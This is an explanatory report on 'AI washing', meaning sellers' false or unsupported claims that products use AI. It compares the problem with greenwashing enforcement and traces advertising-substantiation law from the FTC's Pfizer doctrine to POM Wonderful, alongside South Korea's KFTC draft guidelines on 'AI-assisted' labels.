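# Evidence Requirements for AI Product Claims: Is Greenwashing Enforcement a Model for "AI-Assisted" Labels?

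## AI washing, greenwashing and the question of a common rule

Refrigerators, robot vacuum cleaners, electric fans and even beds now carry the label "AI". Lawyers and regulators use the term "AI washing" for a seller's false, exaggerated or unsupported claims that a product uses AI or that its AI does something. The name comes from greenwashing, which means making environmental claims of this kind about a product or firm.

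In October 2026 the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC), which enforces South Korea's law on labelling and advertising, released a draft guideline on AI advertising. 양 (2026), in *무늬만 AI 제품, 부당광고 될 수도…공정위, ‘AI 워싱’ 기준 마련*, printed one of the KFTC's illustrations, a sample advertisement for an "AI" version of an everyday product, the electric hot-water mat, which lies on a bed and warms the sleeper with heated water.

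A buyer of such a mat can check its size and price and, after a night at home, whether it got warm and stayed warm. It is harder to establish whether the mat uses AI. A plain thermostat cuts the power when a sensor reads the chosen temperature and restores it when the reading falls. A program that had learned its owner's habits might keep the bed just as warm, and the buyer could not tell the two apart from the outside. Yet the KFTC's draft depends on that difference. 양 reported that simple sensor control and fixed rules hardly qualify as AI, while a function that learns or draws inferences may. *공정위, ‘AI 워싱’ 광고 기준 마련…가상후기·딥페이크도 판단 대상* (류, 2026) reports that the KFTC intends to look at whether learning, inference or judgement actually serves the product's functions, and not merely at whether the product formally includes the technology.

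Sellers have a financial incentive to label products as AI. In a November 2025 Korea Consumer Agency survey, cited by 양, 57.9% of respondents said they would buy a product with AI even if it cost more than an ordinary one, and those respondents would accept an average premium of 21%. The real premium may be smaller, because people often spend less than they tell a survey they would. Between May and July 2025, the KFTC ran a coordinated check of advertisements on large online marketplaces such as Naver and Coupang. MLex's *South Korean watchdog finds 20 suspect 'AI' ads, guidance coming next year* (2025) reports 20 suspected cases of AI washing in advertisements for home appliances and electronics, where sellers often applied the "AI" label to simple sensor-based automation. The sellers corrected or deleted the advertisements voluntarily.

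### What the two terms cover

Both definitions cover "unsupported" claims, which can include claims that happen to be true. A firm that advertises 95% accuracy without measuring it has made an unsupported claim, even if a later test confirms the figure. Some definitions are narrower. The KFTC's 2025 statement referred to "AI" labels on products with no AI or only minimal functions. Lena Kempe, a lawyer who has served as general counsel to technology companies, defines AI washing as misrepresenting how much a product or service uses AI, and gives as one example a company that calls basic automation "AI". Bloomberg Law's *AI Washing Erodes Consumer and Investor Trust, Raises Legal Risk* (2024) also counts firms that hide the people who do part of the work.

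All of these definitions share a weakness. A claim to use AI can be false only if there is a line between what counts as AI and what doesn't, and Fernandes, Glonina and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Washing* that no uniform legal definition exists. They wrote for the International Trademark Association, whose working group surveyed the law in Australia and New Zealand, Brazil, China, Europe and the United States. They conclude that without a legal definition, the brand owner has to judge whether a claim might be unlawful. The uncertainty is greatest for simple devices such as thermostats and sensors, a group that includes the heated mat.

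Greenwashing claims also use vague terms. In November 2025 the Korea Consumer Agency examined six online markets and found 53 advertisements that presented synthetic goods as "eco-leather" or "nature-friendly" without evidence of any environmental benefit. Leatherbiz's *Korea consumer agency flags "synthetic leather" greenwashing* (2026) adds that 36 of the 53 claims appeared in the product's name, and that synthetic leather is a petroleum product.

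Greenwashing can also involve applying a true claim about one part to the whole product. The Asia Business Daily's *Using 'Eco-friendly' Recklessly Is 'Deceptive Advertising'... Fair Trade Commission Implements Greenwashing Guidelines* gives the KFTC's example of a bed in which only the mattress is certified as eco-friendly. A seller who advertises the entire bed as certified may be deceiving buyers. The KFTC's 2026 draft covers a similar AI claim, in which an appliance maker uses a learning algorithm for one minor function but advertises the whole appliance as running on AI.

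### Where the comparison came from

Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), compared AI washing to greenwashing on 5 December 2023 at an AI conference in Washington held by The Messenger, a news outlet. PYMNTS's *SEC Chair Gensler Cautions Companies Against Inflating Their AI Claims* quotes him as saying, "One shouldn't greenwash, and one shouldn't AI wash." Konnath (2023), in *SEC Chair Warns Businesses Against AI Washing*, reported the remark the same day as a warning about misleading investors. CNN (2024) reported that Gensler warned in a February 2024 speech that publicly traded companies that misrepresent their use of AI may harm investors and break securities law.

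According to the law firm Mintz (2023), Gensler's remarks echoed concerns already voiced by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive trade practices, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. *Warning on AI Washing* (2025), from the law firm Bracewell, describes another precedent besides greenwashing, "cloudwashing", in which companies promoted products as cloud-based when they merely delivered them over the internet.

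In 2023, Gensler compared AI washing with greenwashing. He proposed relying on existing securities law, which already required "full, fair and truthful" disclosure and covered companies' statements about AI like any others. His remark gives no argument for applying the rules that regulators wrote for environmental labels to the label on an "AI-assisted" rice cooker.

### How the law handles advertising

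Consumer-protection law starts from the premise that sellers know more than buyers. The KFTC's *표시∙광고의 공정화 제도*, an old training lecture, gives the usual reasoning. Sellers tend to hide unfavourable facts and exaggerate favourable ones, so buyers choose on distorted information and resources flow to the wrong products. The state intervenes so that buyers get accurate information.

The main instrument of consumer protection law is a general ban on misleading practices, which names no particular technology and so covers new ones without amendment. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair and deceptive practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a representation or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The EU's Unfair Commercial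 Practices Directive of 2005 (UCPD) contains a similar test, based on the average consumer's decision to buy. South Korea's KFTC weighs the type of conduct, the likelihood that consumers will misunderstand and the harm to fair trade. Regulators do not ordinarily have to prove that the seller meant to deceive.

Several kinds of body enforce these bans, and their powers differ a good deal.

| Body | What it enforces | What it can do |
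|---|---|---|
| FTC (United States) | Section 5 of the FTC Act | Order a firm to stop, or ask a federal court to do so; seek penalties from firms that break an order or a specific rule; obtain refunds in some cases |
| US state attorneys general | State consumer-protection statutes | Sue for injunctions, refunds and civil penalties |
| KFTC (South Korea) | Fair Labeling and Advertising Act | Demand evidence, suspend an advertisement, order corrective measures, impose fines |
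| Competition and Markets Authority (UK) | Consumer law, including the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Decide without a court that a firm broke the law; order redress; fine up to 10% of worldwide turnover |
| Advertising Standards Authority (UK) | The advertising industry's own codes | Require an advertiser to withdraw or change an advertisement and publish the ruling; it cannot fine |
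| Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, with a separate regulator for financial products | Australian Consumer Law | Issue infringement notices; sue in court for penalties, injunctions and corrective notices |
| EU national authorities | National laws that implement the UCPD | Order a firm to stop, and fine it, with details that vary by country; in coordinated cross-border cases the maximum fine must be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned |

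In Korea, the KFTC can ask a firm for the evidence behind an advertisement, and the firm has 15 days to produce it. If the advertisement keeps running without evidence, the KFTC may order its suspension, according to the Seoul business daily 헤럴드경제's account of the 2026 rules. Large fines can follow. In November 2026 the KFTC proposed corrective measures and a fine against Apple over iPhone 16 advertisements for AI features, some of which were not available in Korean when promised. Lee (2026), in *Apple Korea faces potential $50 mil. fine over 'deceptive' iPhone AI ads*, put the possible fine at 67 billion won, or 2% of the sales that the KFTC connected with the advertisements. Apple had six weeks from receiving the examination report to answer in writing, so the fine was still a proposal.

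Other firms correct the problem themselves. Financial News (2026) reported on a KFTC investigation of clothing sellers that had overstated the down or cashmere in their products. Before or during the investigation, the companies deleted or revised the advertisements or stopped selling the products, and gave refunds. Shoppers cannot see the down inside a jacket, just as they cannot see the software inside a mat.

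In the United States, the advertising industry also regulates itself through the National Advertising Division (NAD) of BBB National Programs. This private body reviews advertisements and recommends changes, which companies adopt voluntarily.

### Facts, praise and impressions

A seller must hold evidence for any objective claim in an advertisement, normally before making it. This duty is known as substantiation. A claim is objective if somebody could show it to be true or false by measuring, counting or inspecting. Examples are that a mat reaches 40 degrees in ten minutes, or that a brand is "No. 1 in customer satisfaction", an expression the KFTC lists among those needing proof. Puffery, such as "the cosiest night of your life", needs no evidence because it is vague praise that no reasonable buyer treats as fact.

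Whether a claim is puffery depends on its context. "Smartest" sounds like puffery, but the NAD reviewed Samsung's use of the word for its Bespoke refrigerators and, in June 2025, found certain of the claims supported, so it must have considered the word open to evidence. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Samsung Bespoke Refrigerator Claims Supported* (2025) adds that the NAD recommended changes to other claims, including some about AI. Laura Protzmann, writing as an NAD attorney in *AI Washing and the Law*, observes that regulators, competitors and litigators now pursue AI claims that people once dismissed as puffery. Both the KFTC's draft and Kempe's account of the FTC staff's views treat the word "AI" as a factual statement about how a product works, so a seller could hardly defend the mat's label as puffery.

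Literal truth does not settle the matter either, because regulators judge the net impression, which is what a reasonable buyer takes from an advertisement as a whole, including what it implies. NTU's *Artificial intelligence or artificial marketing?* (2024) describes an engineer, Leong Jun Wei, who was looking at laptops with an "AI" label at a technology fair in Singapore in August 2024. Leong was unsure what the AI did, but expected it to work better than the equivalent without AI. A regulator would want to know what most buyers thought, which one engineer's view cannot show. If most of them reason as Leong did, an "AI" label with no explanation implies that the product is superior.

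Pictures and omissions also shape the impression an advertisement gives. Protzmann cites Google's promotional material for its Gemini AI, which drew questions because the demonstrations implied smooth real-time performance that the product might not consistently deliver. Protzmann warns that such demonstrations can mislead without a false sentence. The KFTC's draft gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that recognises objects only when connected to a dedicated app. An advertisement that omits the app may deceive even though the AI is real.

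### Buyers and investors

False statements about AI can mislead both customers and investors. Consumer-protection law covers someone who relies on the heated mat's label to choose between mats, while securities law covers someone who buys shares in the mat's maker and relies on its statements to judge what the firm is worth. In the United States, the SEC fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 in March 2024 over AI claims. In April 2025 it filed a complaint against the former head of Nate, a start-up that had sought investment in a supposedly AI-powered shopping app while contract workers entered the orders by hand.

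The FTC's August 2025 case against Air AI, a seller of business coaching and support services, concerned claims made to customers. According to DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI-washing case* (2025), the company allegedly told buyers that its AI tool could operate autonomously and let them replace employees or avoid hiring any. Fernandes and colleagues also report alleged promises of substantial earnings and refund guarantees that the company did not honour. The buyers were people in business, so the protection extends beyond households.

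Greenwashing disputes also divide into investor and consumer cases. Shareholders of Danimer Scientific sued in 2021 over allegedly overstated sustainability claims, while Bracewell lists consumer class actions against Keurig Green Mountain, 7-Eleven and H&M. An "AI-powered" or "AI-assisted" label on a product addresses its buyers, so the relevant branch of law is consumer protection. Gensler's comparison concerns securities law and would have to be adapted to consumer protection before it could apply to such labels.

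Misleading AI labels are already unlawful wherever a general ban applies, and Fernandes and colleagues found existing law generally adequate, with no need for new provisions. They also found no groundbreaking court decision on AI washing, so their conclusion rests more on the scope of the statutes than on results in court. Environmental claims fall under the same general bans, but regulators have added guidance on what a word such as "eco-friendly" may cover, requirements for evidence before publication, and sweeps of whole markets. South Korea has begun to join the two fields. 김 (2026), in *AI 성능 광고하려면 실증자료 갖춰야…공정위, 실증고시 개정 시행*, reported that from 3 September 2026 the KFTC's notice on advertising evidence would expressly cover performance claims based on AI. The June draft of that notice had grouped the use of AI with eco-friendliness and carbon reduction. It remains an open question whether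 other countries should apply the evidence duties, wording rules and enforcement methods developed for environmental claims to AI labels, and whether South Korea should extend to AI those it has not yet tried there.

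## What an "AI-assisted" label tells a buyer

A duty to hold evidence applies to a particular claim, so a regulator has to decide what a label claims before asking for proof. The words "AI-assisted" on a rice cooker can make five different claims. A presence claim is that the product contains or uses AI. A role claim is about how much of the product's work the AI does, and "AI-assisted", read literally, is a role claim. A performance claim is about how well the AI works, often given as an accuracy rate. A comparison claim is that the product is better than a rival's, or than the seller's own model without AI. An outcome claim is about what the buyer will gain, such as time, money or energy saved.

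| Kind of claim | On the rice cooker | False if |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The cooker contains a trained model | It runs a fixed heating programme |
| Role | The model helps to set heat and time | The model only adjusts the display |
| Performance | The model recognises the type of rice 95 times in 100 | It manages 70 |
| Comparison | It cooks better than the maker's ordinary cooker | Tasters cannot tell the two bowls apart |
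| Outcome | The household wastes less rice and electricity | Waste and bills stay the same |

Suppose a rice cooker's carton says only "AI-assisted cooking", and the claim is literally true. A small trained model reads the weight and temperature of the rice and adjusts the last ten minutes of heating. A shop displays the cooker beside the maker's ordinary model and charges 40,000 won more for it. The label is the only difference buyers can see to explain the price, so they conclude that the AI does something important, and then that this cooker makes better rice than the ordinary one. If the carton also shows a steaming bowl and a parent playing with a child, some buyers will expect a free half-hour every evening. The net impression now includes an outcome that the words on the carton don't state. The engineer whom NTU described at the Singapore technology fair had already made the comparison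 with an ordinary product from the label alone.

A single phrase can also move from claiming that a product uses AI to claiming that AI improves it. In June 2026 the KFTC published a draft notice on advertising evidence that included "safer with AI technology" as an example of wording that needs proof. The phrase implies that the product is safer than an alternative and that AI is the reason. A heater might use AI but be safer only because of thicker insulation, which could make the phrase false. The law firm Shin & Kim (2026), in *「표시·광고 실증에 관한 운영」 고시 개정안의 주요 내용과 시사점*, advised advertisers who credit AI with better safety, accuracy, efficiency or convenience to obtain evidence of that effect beforehand.

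The FTC's staff suggested a similar set of distinctions in 2023. *AI-washing* (Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, 2025) lists the four questions that the staff put to advertisers: whether the seller exaggerates what the AI product can do, whether it promises better results than a product without AI, whether it knows the risks, and whether the product uses AI at all. These questions cover performance, comparison and presence, but they omit the AI's role, which is the one claim that "assisted" makes on its face.

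### Where AI begins

A claim that AI is present is only as clear as the meaning of "AI". The definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), revised in November 2023, describes an AI system as a machine that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions, text, recommendations or decisions, that can affect its surroundings. Article 3 of the EU's 2024 AI Act uses nearly the same wording, and both definitions depend on the word "infer".

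A thermostat does not infer anything, because it only carries out a rule that an engineer wrote. Recital 12 of the AI Act expressly excludes systems that automatically execute operations under rules defined only by people. The OECD's definition has no such exclusion, though its wording suggests the same distinction.

The line is less clear than the thermostat example suggests. Recital 12 also covers logic-based systems that reason from knowledge encoded by experts, so a program built on hand-written rules can still meet the definition. Some programs that use data fall outside it, because the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines exclude simple prediction methods such as forecasting from an average of past values. A heated mat that set tonight's temperature by averaging its owner's last seven settings would probably fall outside the EU definition. Its maker could still say, with some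 justification, that the mat learns, which counts in favour of the AI label under the KFTC's draft. The same mat might therefore count as an AI product in South Korea but not in the EU.

South Korea's AI Basic Act also defines AI, as the electronic reproduction of human abilities such as learning, inference, perception and judgement. According to Shin & Kim's April 2026 briefing on endorsement rules, the KFTC took its concept of AI from that Act when it drafted rules for advertisements with computer-generated people. "Perception" is broad enough that a seller could stretch it to cover a motion sensor. However, the Seoul newspaper Edaily (2026) reported in *"자동 온도 조절이 인공지능?"* that under the KFTC's advertising draft, neither motion sensing nor automatic temperature control makes a product AI.

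Even if everyone agreed on what counts as AI, a "contains AI" label could still mislead buyers. Neither the OECD nor the EU definition requires the AI to do a minimum share of the product's work. If a trained model in the rice cooker only dimmed the display at night, the cooker would contain an AI system, but the model would have no effect on the rice. The KFTC's draft addresses this problem by considering whether the AI serves the product's functions.

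A model that was trained once at the factory and then frozen still counts as AI under both the EU and OECD definitions. Under the EU text a system "may" adapt, and the OECD treats adaptiveness as something that varies between systems. Many buyers would probably take "AI" on a cooker to mean that it will learn their tastes, which a frozen model never will. Legislators wrote these definitions to decide which systems should carry legal duties. They are a poor guide to what shoppers understand by "AI-assisted", which is what matters in advertising law.

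### The word "assisted" on hard cases

*단순 타이머인데 'AI 딥러닝'?* (김현구, 2026) takes its headline from the plainest case, a simple timer sold as "AI deep learning". Deep learning means training a many-layered network on large amounts of data, and a timer has nothing to train. Someone who bought a clothes dryer with that label would expect it to judge when the laundry was dry, but it would stop when its set time ran out. Changing the label to "AI-assisted" would make the claim milder but still false, because the machine contains no AI.

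The label is harder to judge on a writing program. Suppose a program suggests the next sentence as its user types, and the user rejects nine suggestions out of ten. "AI-assisted writing" is accurate about both the presence of AI and its role, since the person does most of the work and the program helps a little. But a reasonable buyer would also infer that the help is worth having. That depends on how much the rejected suggestions slow the user down. If the user dismisses each one at a glance, the accepted suggestion may save more time than the other nine take. If each one interrupts a train of thought, the program makes writing slower. The seller could only find out by measuring how long people take to write with and without the program.

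A buyer who sees "AI-assisted" on a novel cannot tell whether the novelist ran a spelling check or had a model draft every chapter and then tidied the result. "Assisted" suggests that a person led the work, but it sets no minimum or maximum for how much the AI did.

Some products are developed with AI but contain none. A buyer who reads "AI-assisted formula" on a shampoo bottle would not expect software in it, but would infer that a computer helped the chemists find a mixture they would otherwise have missed, and that hair will look better for it. The label therefore implies a comparison and an outcome, though it is based only on how the shampoo was developed. In September 2023 Coca-Cola presented a drink, Y3000 Zero Sugar, as co-created with AI. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla cite it as a possible overstatement because the company gave no real explanation of how the AI took part. In its 2023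 advice, the FTC warned that using an AI tool in development is not the same as having AI in the product. A shampoo seller can easily follow that warning by writing "we used an AI model to screen ingredients," which describes what happened and leaves the seller to prove separately that the shampoo is any better.

For some services, the question is how much of the work people do. Amazon's Just Walk Out system lets customers take goods from a shop and leave without queuing, while cameras and sensors work out the bill. KB Think, a Korean financial group's information site, cites two headlines from April 2024. Business Insider's headline was that the system "actually uses 1,000 people in India". Two weeks later, The Verge reported that Amazon insists the system is not secretly run by workers watching shoppers. The dispute is over what the workers do. If they check a sample of purchases to correct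 the model, shoppers have the automated service they expected. If they settle a large share of the bills, a reasonable customer has misjudged how well the technology works and how many strangers see the footage. Calling the system "AI-assisted" would claim less than calling it automated, because the label warns customers that people are involved. It would be false only for a service in which people did everything, as workers allegedly did at the shopping start-up Nate.

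Finally, a product's AI may work only under conditions that the label leaves out. The KFTC's example is a robot vacuum cleaner that recognises objects only through a dedicated app. According to 류, the draft also requires the advertisement to disclose if the machine has trouble with small things such as thin cables or socks. A buyer who reads "AI object recognition" expects the cleaner to steer around a sock, and a buyer without a smartphone pays extra for a feature they can't use. Changing the claim to "AI-assisted cleaning" would not fix the omission, because "assisted" describes only how much the AI does, and the buyer needs to know when it works.

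### Labels that disclose, and labels that deny

All of these labels exist to sell, but some laws require AI labels to put people on their guard. The best-known example is Article 50 of the EU AI Act, and *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, gives August 2026 as its effective date. Under Article 50, people must be able to learn that they are talking to a machine unless this is obvious. Companies that provide generative systems must mark the output so that software can detect it, and firms that publish deepfakes must disclose them. The marking duty has an exception for systems that merely assist with standard editing, so the maker of a grammar checker could truthfully advertise "AI-assisted writing" without having to mark the corrected text.

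South Korea's AI Basic Act places a similar marking duty on AI businesses. 홍 (2026), in *AI 생성물 표시, 유통 플랫폼 책임은 공백*, reported that a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee criticized the duty at a Seoul seminar for not covering the social networks and streaming services through which AI-generated material spreads. Advertisers have a separate duty to label AI-generated people in Korean advertisements with the words "virtual figure", in force since June 2026 according to Financial News' *Don't Be Fooled by AI Doctors... Ads Must Now Label 'Virtual Figures'* (2026).

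One shampoo advertisement could carry both kinds of label, "AI-assisted formula" across the top and "virtual figure" under the model. The seller chooses the formula label and wants buyers to notice it, but prints the other because the KFTC requires it and might prefer that buyers overlook it. A false formula label overstates a claim, so a duty to hold evidence for claims suits it. That duty does little about a missing "virtual figure" label, and sellers usually break disclosure rules by leaving the disclosure out.

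Studies of disclosure labels have given mixed results. Choi and colleagues examined the economic consequences of labelling AI-generated summaries of customer reviews and, according to their title, the disclosure backfired. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) compared persuasive messages labelled as the work of an AI, labelled as the work of a human, or left unlabelled. The AI label did not make the messages less persuasive, and the researchers found no reliable effect among readers with either more or less knowledge or experience of AI. 김 and 문 (2026), in *“Made with AI” 투명성의 역설*, tested whether an AI label on an advertisement changes how authentic it seems and, through that, trust in the brand. A label may have mattered on review summaries, but not on persuasive messages, because shoppers use the summaries to decide what to buy, while readers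 could weigh the messages' arguments for themselves.

Sellers also advertise the absence of AI. *What is "human-washing"?*, from GZERO Media, describes a start-up that declared "We're not AIs" in an advertisement featuring a deepfake of its chief executive. The AI researcher Emily Dardaman called this human-washing. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla count false denials as a form of AI washing, which they divide into "deceptive boasting" and "deceptive denial". Most legal definitions cover only the boasting. A regulator's definition of AI affects both kinds of claim. A broad definition makes "AI-powered" easy to justify and "no AI" hard. Under it, a maker of handmade goods who schedules deliveries with a forecasting program might not be able to claim "no AI". A narrow definition has the reverse effect.

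"Human-made" raises the same problem of degree as "AI-assisted". A buyer of a human-made greetings card would infer that a person drew the picture and would probably not mind if software had cleaned up the scan. It is less clear whether the buyer would mind if the person had traced an AI's sketch.

### What the label is worth to buyers

The 21% premium in the Korea Consumer Agency's survey came only from the respondents who were willing to pay extra for AI. If the other 42.1% would pay nothing more, the average across all respondents falls to about 12%. AI Matters' *AI Home Appliances Gain Ground* reports on a second Korean survey, a 2025 Opensurvey poll of 1,500 adults aged 20 to 59. Eight in ten would choose AI features in an appliance if they cost nothing more, but that doesn't show they would pay a fifth more for them. High prices and privacy were the main worries, and fewer than one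 in ten had adopted such appliances.

Both surveys asked people what they thought they would do. Experiments can vary the label alone and compare the answers. Mesut Cicek, a marketing researcher at Washington State University, and colleagues including Dogan Gursoy published six such experiments in 2024 and found that the label put buyers off. Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024) describes one in which two groups read the same description of a smart television, except that one version included the term "artificial intelligence". The group that saw the term was less inclined to buy. The researchers traced the drop to lower emotional trust, and found the effect stronger for products that people considered risky.

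The measured effect of an "AI" label also depends on the wording it is compared with. Gursoy told Fortune (2024) that purchase intention fell "in every single case" when the team wrote "AI" instead of "high tech". That shows "high tech" was the more appealing claim, but it can't show that "AI" is worse than making no such claim at all. The television test, as the university described it, comes closer to answering that question.

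Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) also varied whether the claim was true. They recruited 401 US adults online and asked them to imagine buying cover from a fictitious health insurer, PWXL, which claimed either to use AI or not to use it. On the next screen, participants read that they had fallen ill and received less cover than they had expected, and learned whether the company had in fact used AI to calculate it. They then rated how likely they were to renew, from 1 to 7.

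| What the insurer claimed | It did use AI | It did not use AI |
|---|---|---|
| "We use AI" | 2.04 | 2.22 |
| "We do not use AI" | 1.95 | 3.06 |

A truthful "no AI" claim earned the best score by far, and a false one scored more than a point lower. Falsely claiming to use AI appeared to carry no penalty, since the difference between 2.22 and 2.04 was well within chance. The researchers suggest that consumers have come to expect exaggerated AI claims. However, their comparison understates the penalty because it uses an honest AI user, whose score was already very low, as the baseline. The insurer that falsely claimed to use AI scored 0.84 points lower than the one that truthfully said it used none. Every participant had also just been let down over a medical bill, so the scores may reflect whom people blame more than what attracts them to a product.

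Buyers sometimes prefer a firm to use an AI rather than a person. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment with 396 people in which a firm had either an AI or a person police its moral standards. Average purchase intention was higher with the AI, both when the product raised few moral risks (5.14 versus 4.64) and when it raised more (4.86 versus 4.48). The experiment didn't test "AI" labels on products, so it can't settle their value, but it suggests that buyers' reactions depend on the job the AI does, which a bare "AI-assisted" label doesn't specify.

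These results are hard to combine into a single estimate of how much the label is worth to buyers. The surveys covered Koreans' views of home appliances, while the insurance experiment tested Americans' views of health insurance, where the 2024 finding on risk suggests a stronger dislike of AI. The direction of the effect matters less legally than commercially. A label that raises demand for rice cookers and lowers it for insurance is material under the FTC's test in both markets. The insurance result also weakens the case for relying on reputation to keep sellers honest, because the insurer caught falsely claiming to use AI scored no worse than the one that really used it.

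## The duty to hold evidence before advertising

If reputation does not keep sellers honest about AI, the job falls to regulators, who can challenge a claim on two grounds. Under the falsity theory, the regulator has to prove that the claim is untrue. Under the reasonable-basis theory, the regulator argues that the seller lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim. A reasonable basis is the US standard for substantiation, and the amount of evidence it requires depends on the claim, the product and the likely harm. A seller without a reasonable basis breaks the law even if nobody shows that the claim is false.

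Suppose a company advertises that its rice cooker recognises the type of rice 95 times in 100. To prove the claim false, a regulator would have to buy cookers, collect many kinds of rice, run enough trials to rule out chance and defend its method against the company's engineers. To prove that the company lacked a reasonable basis for the claim, the regulator can begin by asking for the company's test results, and if there are none, it has most of its case.

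According to the FTC's *Building a Record on Advertising Meaning and Substantiation* (2002), its staff first establish what claims an advertisement conveys to consumers, and then whether those claims are truthful and substantiated. In a reasonable-basis case, they must also show how much evidence the claim needed, usually through expert witnesses. The seller must have had that evidence before the advertisement ran, whereas in a falsity case it does not matter when either side gathered its evidence.

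### The Pfizer decision

The FTC announced the reasonable-basis theory in July 1972, in a case about Pfizer's television commercials for Un-Burn, a sunburn product. The commercials claimed that Un-Burn "anesthetizes nerves" and "relieves pain fast". The FTC's staff objected that Pfizer had no well-controlled scientific studies to support these claims. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a 1973 note in the Duke Law Journal, reports that Pfizer's evidence came from injecting guinea pigs with benzocaine, the active ingredient, and from medical literature showing that doctors had used benzocaine and menthol on sunburn for at least 50 years. The injections could hardly prove how the product affects human nerves when applied to the skin.

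The Commission held that making a positive claim about a product without a prior reasonable basis is unfair to consumers, because they can't choose rationally and they bear the risk that the product will not work. The manufacturer is better placed to bear that risk because it can check the claim first. The Commission did not require controlled scientific tests for every claim. It also considered unsupported claims unfair to competitors, who might lose customers to them. It dismissed the complaint against Pfizer, but the rule continued to apply.

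Two earlier cases had pointed toward this duty. In 1963 the FTC found it deceptive to claim that an inflatable swimming aid made the wearer "unsinkable". It added that a seller probably had a duty to make reasonable inquiries before making any claim that could injure someone if it were false. In 1970 a federal appeals court enforced an order that barred a jeweller from advertising discounts until it had surveyed prices in its area. The jeweller had advertised discount eyeglasses at $7.50 but had sold fewer than 10 of 1,400 pairs at that price. The Pfizer decision made the duty general, so that it also covers claims that at worst waste the buyer's money.

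Cas Hobbs, who helped draft the opinion as an adviser to the FTC's chairman, later recalled that it shifted the burden of proof in false-advertising cases "in a major and lasting way". In practice, the shift was only partial. The seller now has to produce evidence, but the FTC still has to persuade a judge that the evidence is too weak. Harrison (2017), a lawyer at Venable, cites *U.S. v. Bayer*, in which a federal court in New Jersey ruled that the government cannot meet its burden merely by showing that its own expert disagreed with the science.

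### How much evidence is reasonable

In 1984, after a round of public comment, the FTC (1984) issued a policy statement that is still the main account of the doctrine. It lists six factors that determine how much evidence a claim needs:

- the type of claim
- the type of product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of developing the evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

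These factors work as a sliding scale. A rice cooker that misjudges the rice spoils a meal, and its maker can test it cheaply in a kitchen, so a modest in-house test may be enough. A smoke alarm that misses a fire can kill a family, so its maker needs far stronger evidence even though the tests cost more. In Pfizer, the Commission indicated that only scientific or medical tests would be enough for some hazardous products, while sellers of other products could rely on published literature or the informed judgement of experienced people.

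The 1984 statement also gave the duty a second legal ground. In Pfizer, the FTC had called unsupported claims unfair. In the statement, it added that they are deceptive, because anyone who makes an objective claim implies that they have a reasonable basis for it, and consumers would rely on the claim less if they knew it had none. An unsupported claim that happens to be true therefore still misleads buyers about the evidence behind it.

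The duty covers implied claims as well as express ones. Firms rarely have evidence for claims they don't realize they are making, but the FTC expects them to anticipate reasonable interpretations of their advertisements. A firm that uses an "AI-assisted" label therefore needs evidence for whatever a reasonable buyer takes "assisted" to mean.

The FTC changed how it collected evidence at the same time. From 1971 it had sent identical, publicised demands to whole industries, but in 1984 it concluded that these rounds had been costly for everyone and had produced little or no benefit over individual cases. Since then it has relied on non-public requests to particular companies, either an informal access letter or a civil investigative demand, which is a formal order to hand over documents.

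A firm that advertises without adequate evidence breaks the law even if it finds good evidence later. The FTC may still consider the later evidence when deciding whether a complaint is worth bringing, whether apparent gaps in the earlier evidence matter, and how broad an order should be. If that evidence proves the claim true, the FTC considers a complaint "often inappropriate".

### Claims that state their own proof

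Advertisers can also claim to have a particular kind of evidence. Someone who writes "tests prove" or "doctors recommend" must have at least the support those words describe, whatever the six factors would otherwise have required. US lawyers call these establishment claims, as distinct from efficacy claims, which say that a product works without suggesting that science has proved it. An advertiser who writes "Two university studies show that our cooker makes better rice" must have those two studies. One who writes "scientifically proven", or shows people in white coats beside a graph, must have enough evidence to satisfy the relevant scientists.

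Painkiller cases led to the strictest evidence requirements. The FTC's *In the Matter of Bristol-Myers Company, et al* (1983) barred the maker of Bufferin and Excedrin from advertising that these drugs had been proven safer and more effective than rival pain relievers unless it had two well-controlled clinical tests. The order required only a reasonable basis for other claims, such as freedom from side effects.

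Health and safety claims need "competent and reliable scientific evidence" even when the advertisement does not mention science. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* defines this as evidence that qualified people gathered and evaluated objectively by methods their profession accepts as accurate. For a claim to treat a serious disease, the seller needs at least one randomised controlled trial, a study that assigns people by chance to the treatment or a comparison group. The FTC can seek civil penalties from a firm that receives the notice and then knowingly does what it forbids.

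In December 2022 the FTC widened its advice on dietary supplements to cover all health claims, including those for health apps. Covington's *FTC Issues New Guidance on Health-Related Claims* (2023) reports that the evidence must be sufficient in quality and quantity by the standards of the relevant field, in light of all the reliable research. The FTC generally expects randomised human trials to support claims of health benefits, but it does not set a required number. Cooley's *FTC Revises Health Products Compliance Guidance* (2023) adds that this expectation applies even if the advertisement does not mention tests.

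### POM Wonderful and the limits of the duty

In the leading modern case, *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC*, Judge Srinivasan (2015), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, described how a pomegranate juice company used its research in advertising. By 2010, POM Wonderful's owners and their companies had spent more than $35 million on medical research into their products. In one small study, ten patients with narrowed neck arteries drank the juice for a year and nine did not. The researchers reported that the artery walls thinned by up to 30% in the juice group and thickened by 9% in the other. Two later and larger randomised studies, of 73 and 289 people, found no significant difference between the juice and a placebo. POM kept advertising the 30% figure without mentioning the later studies.

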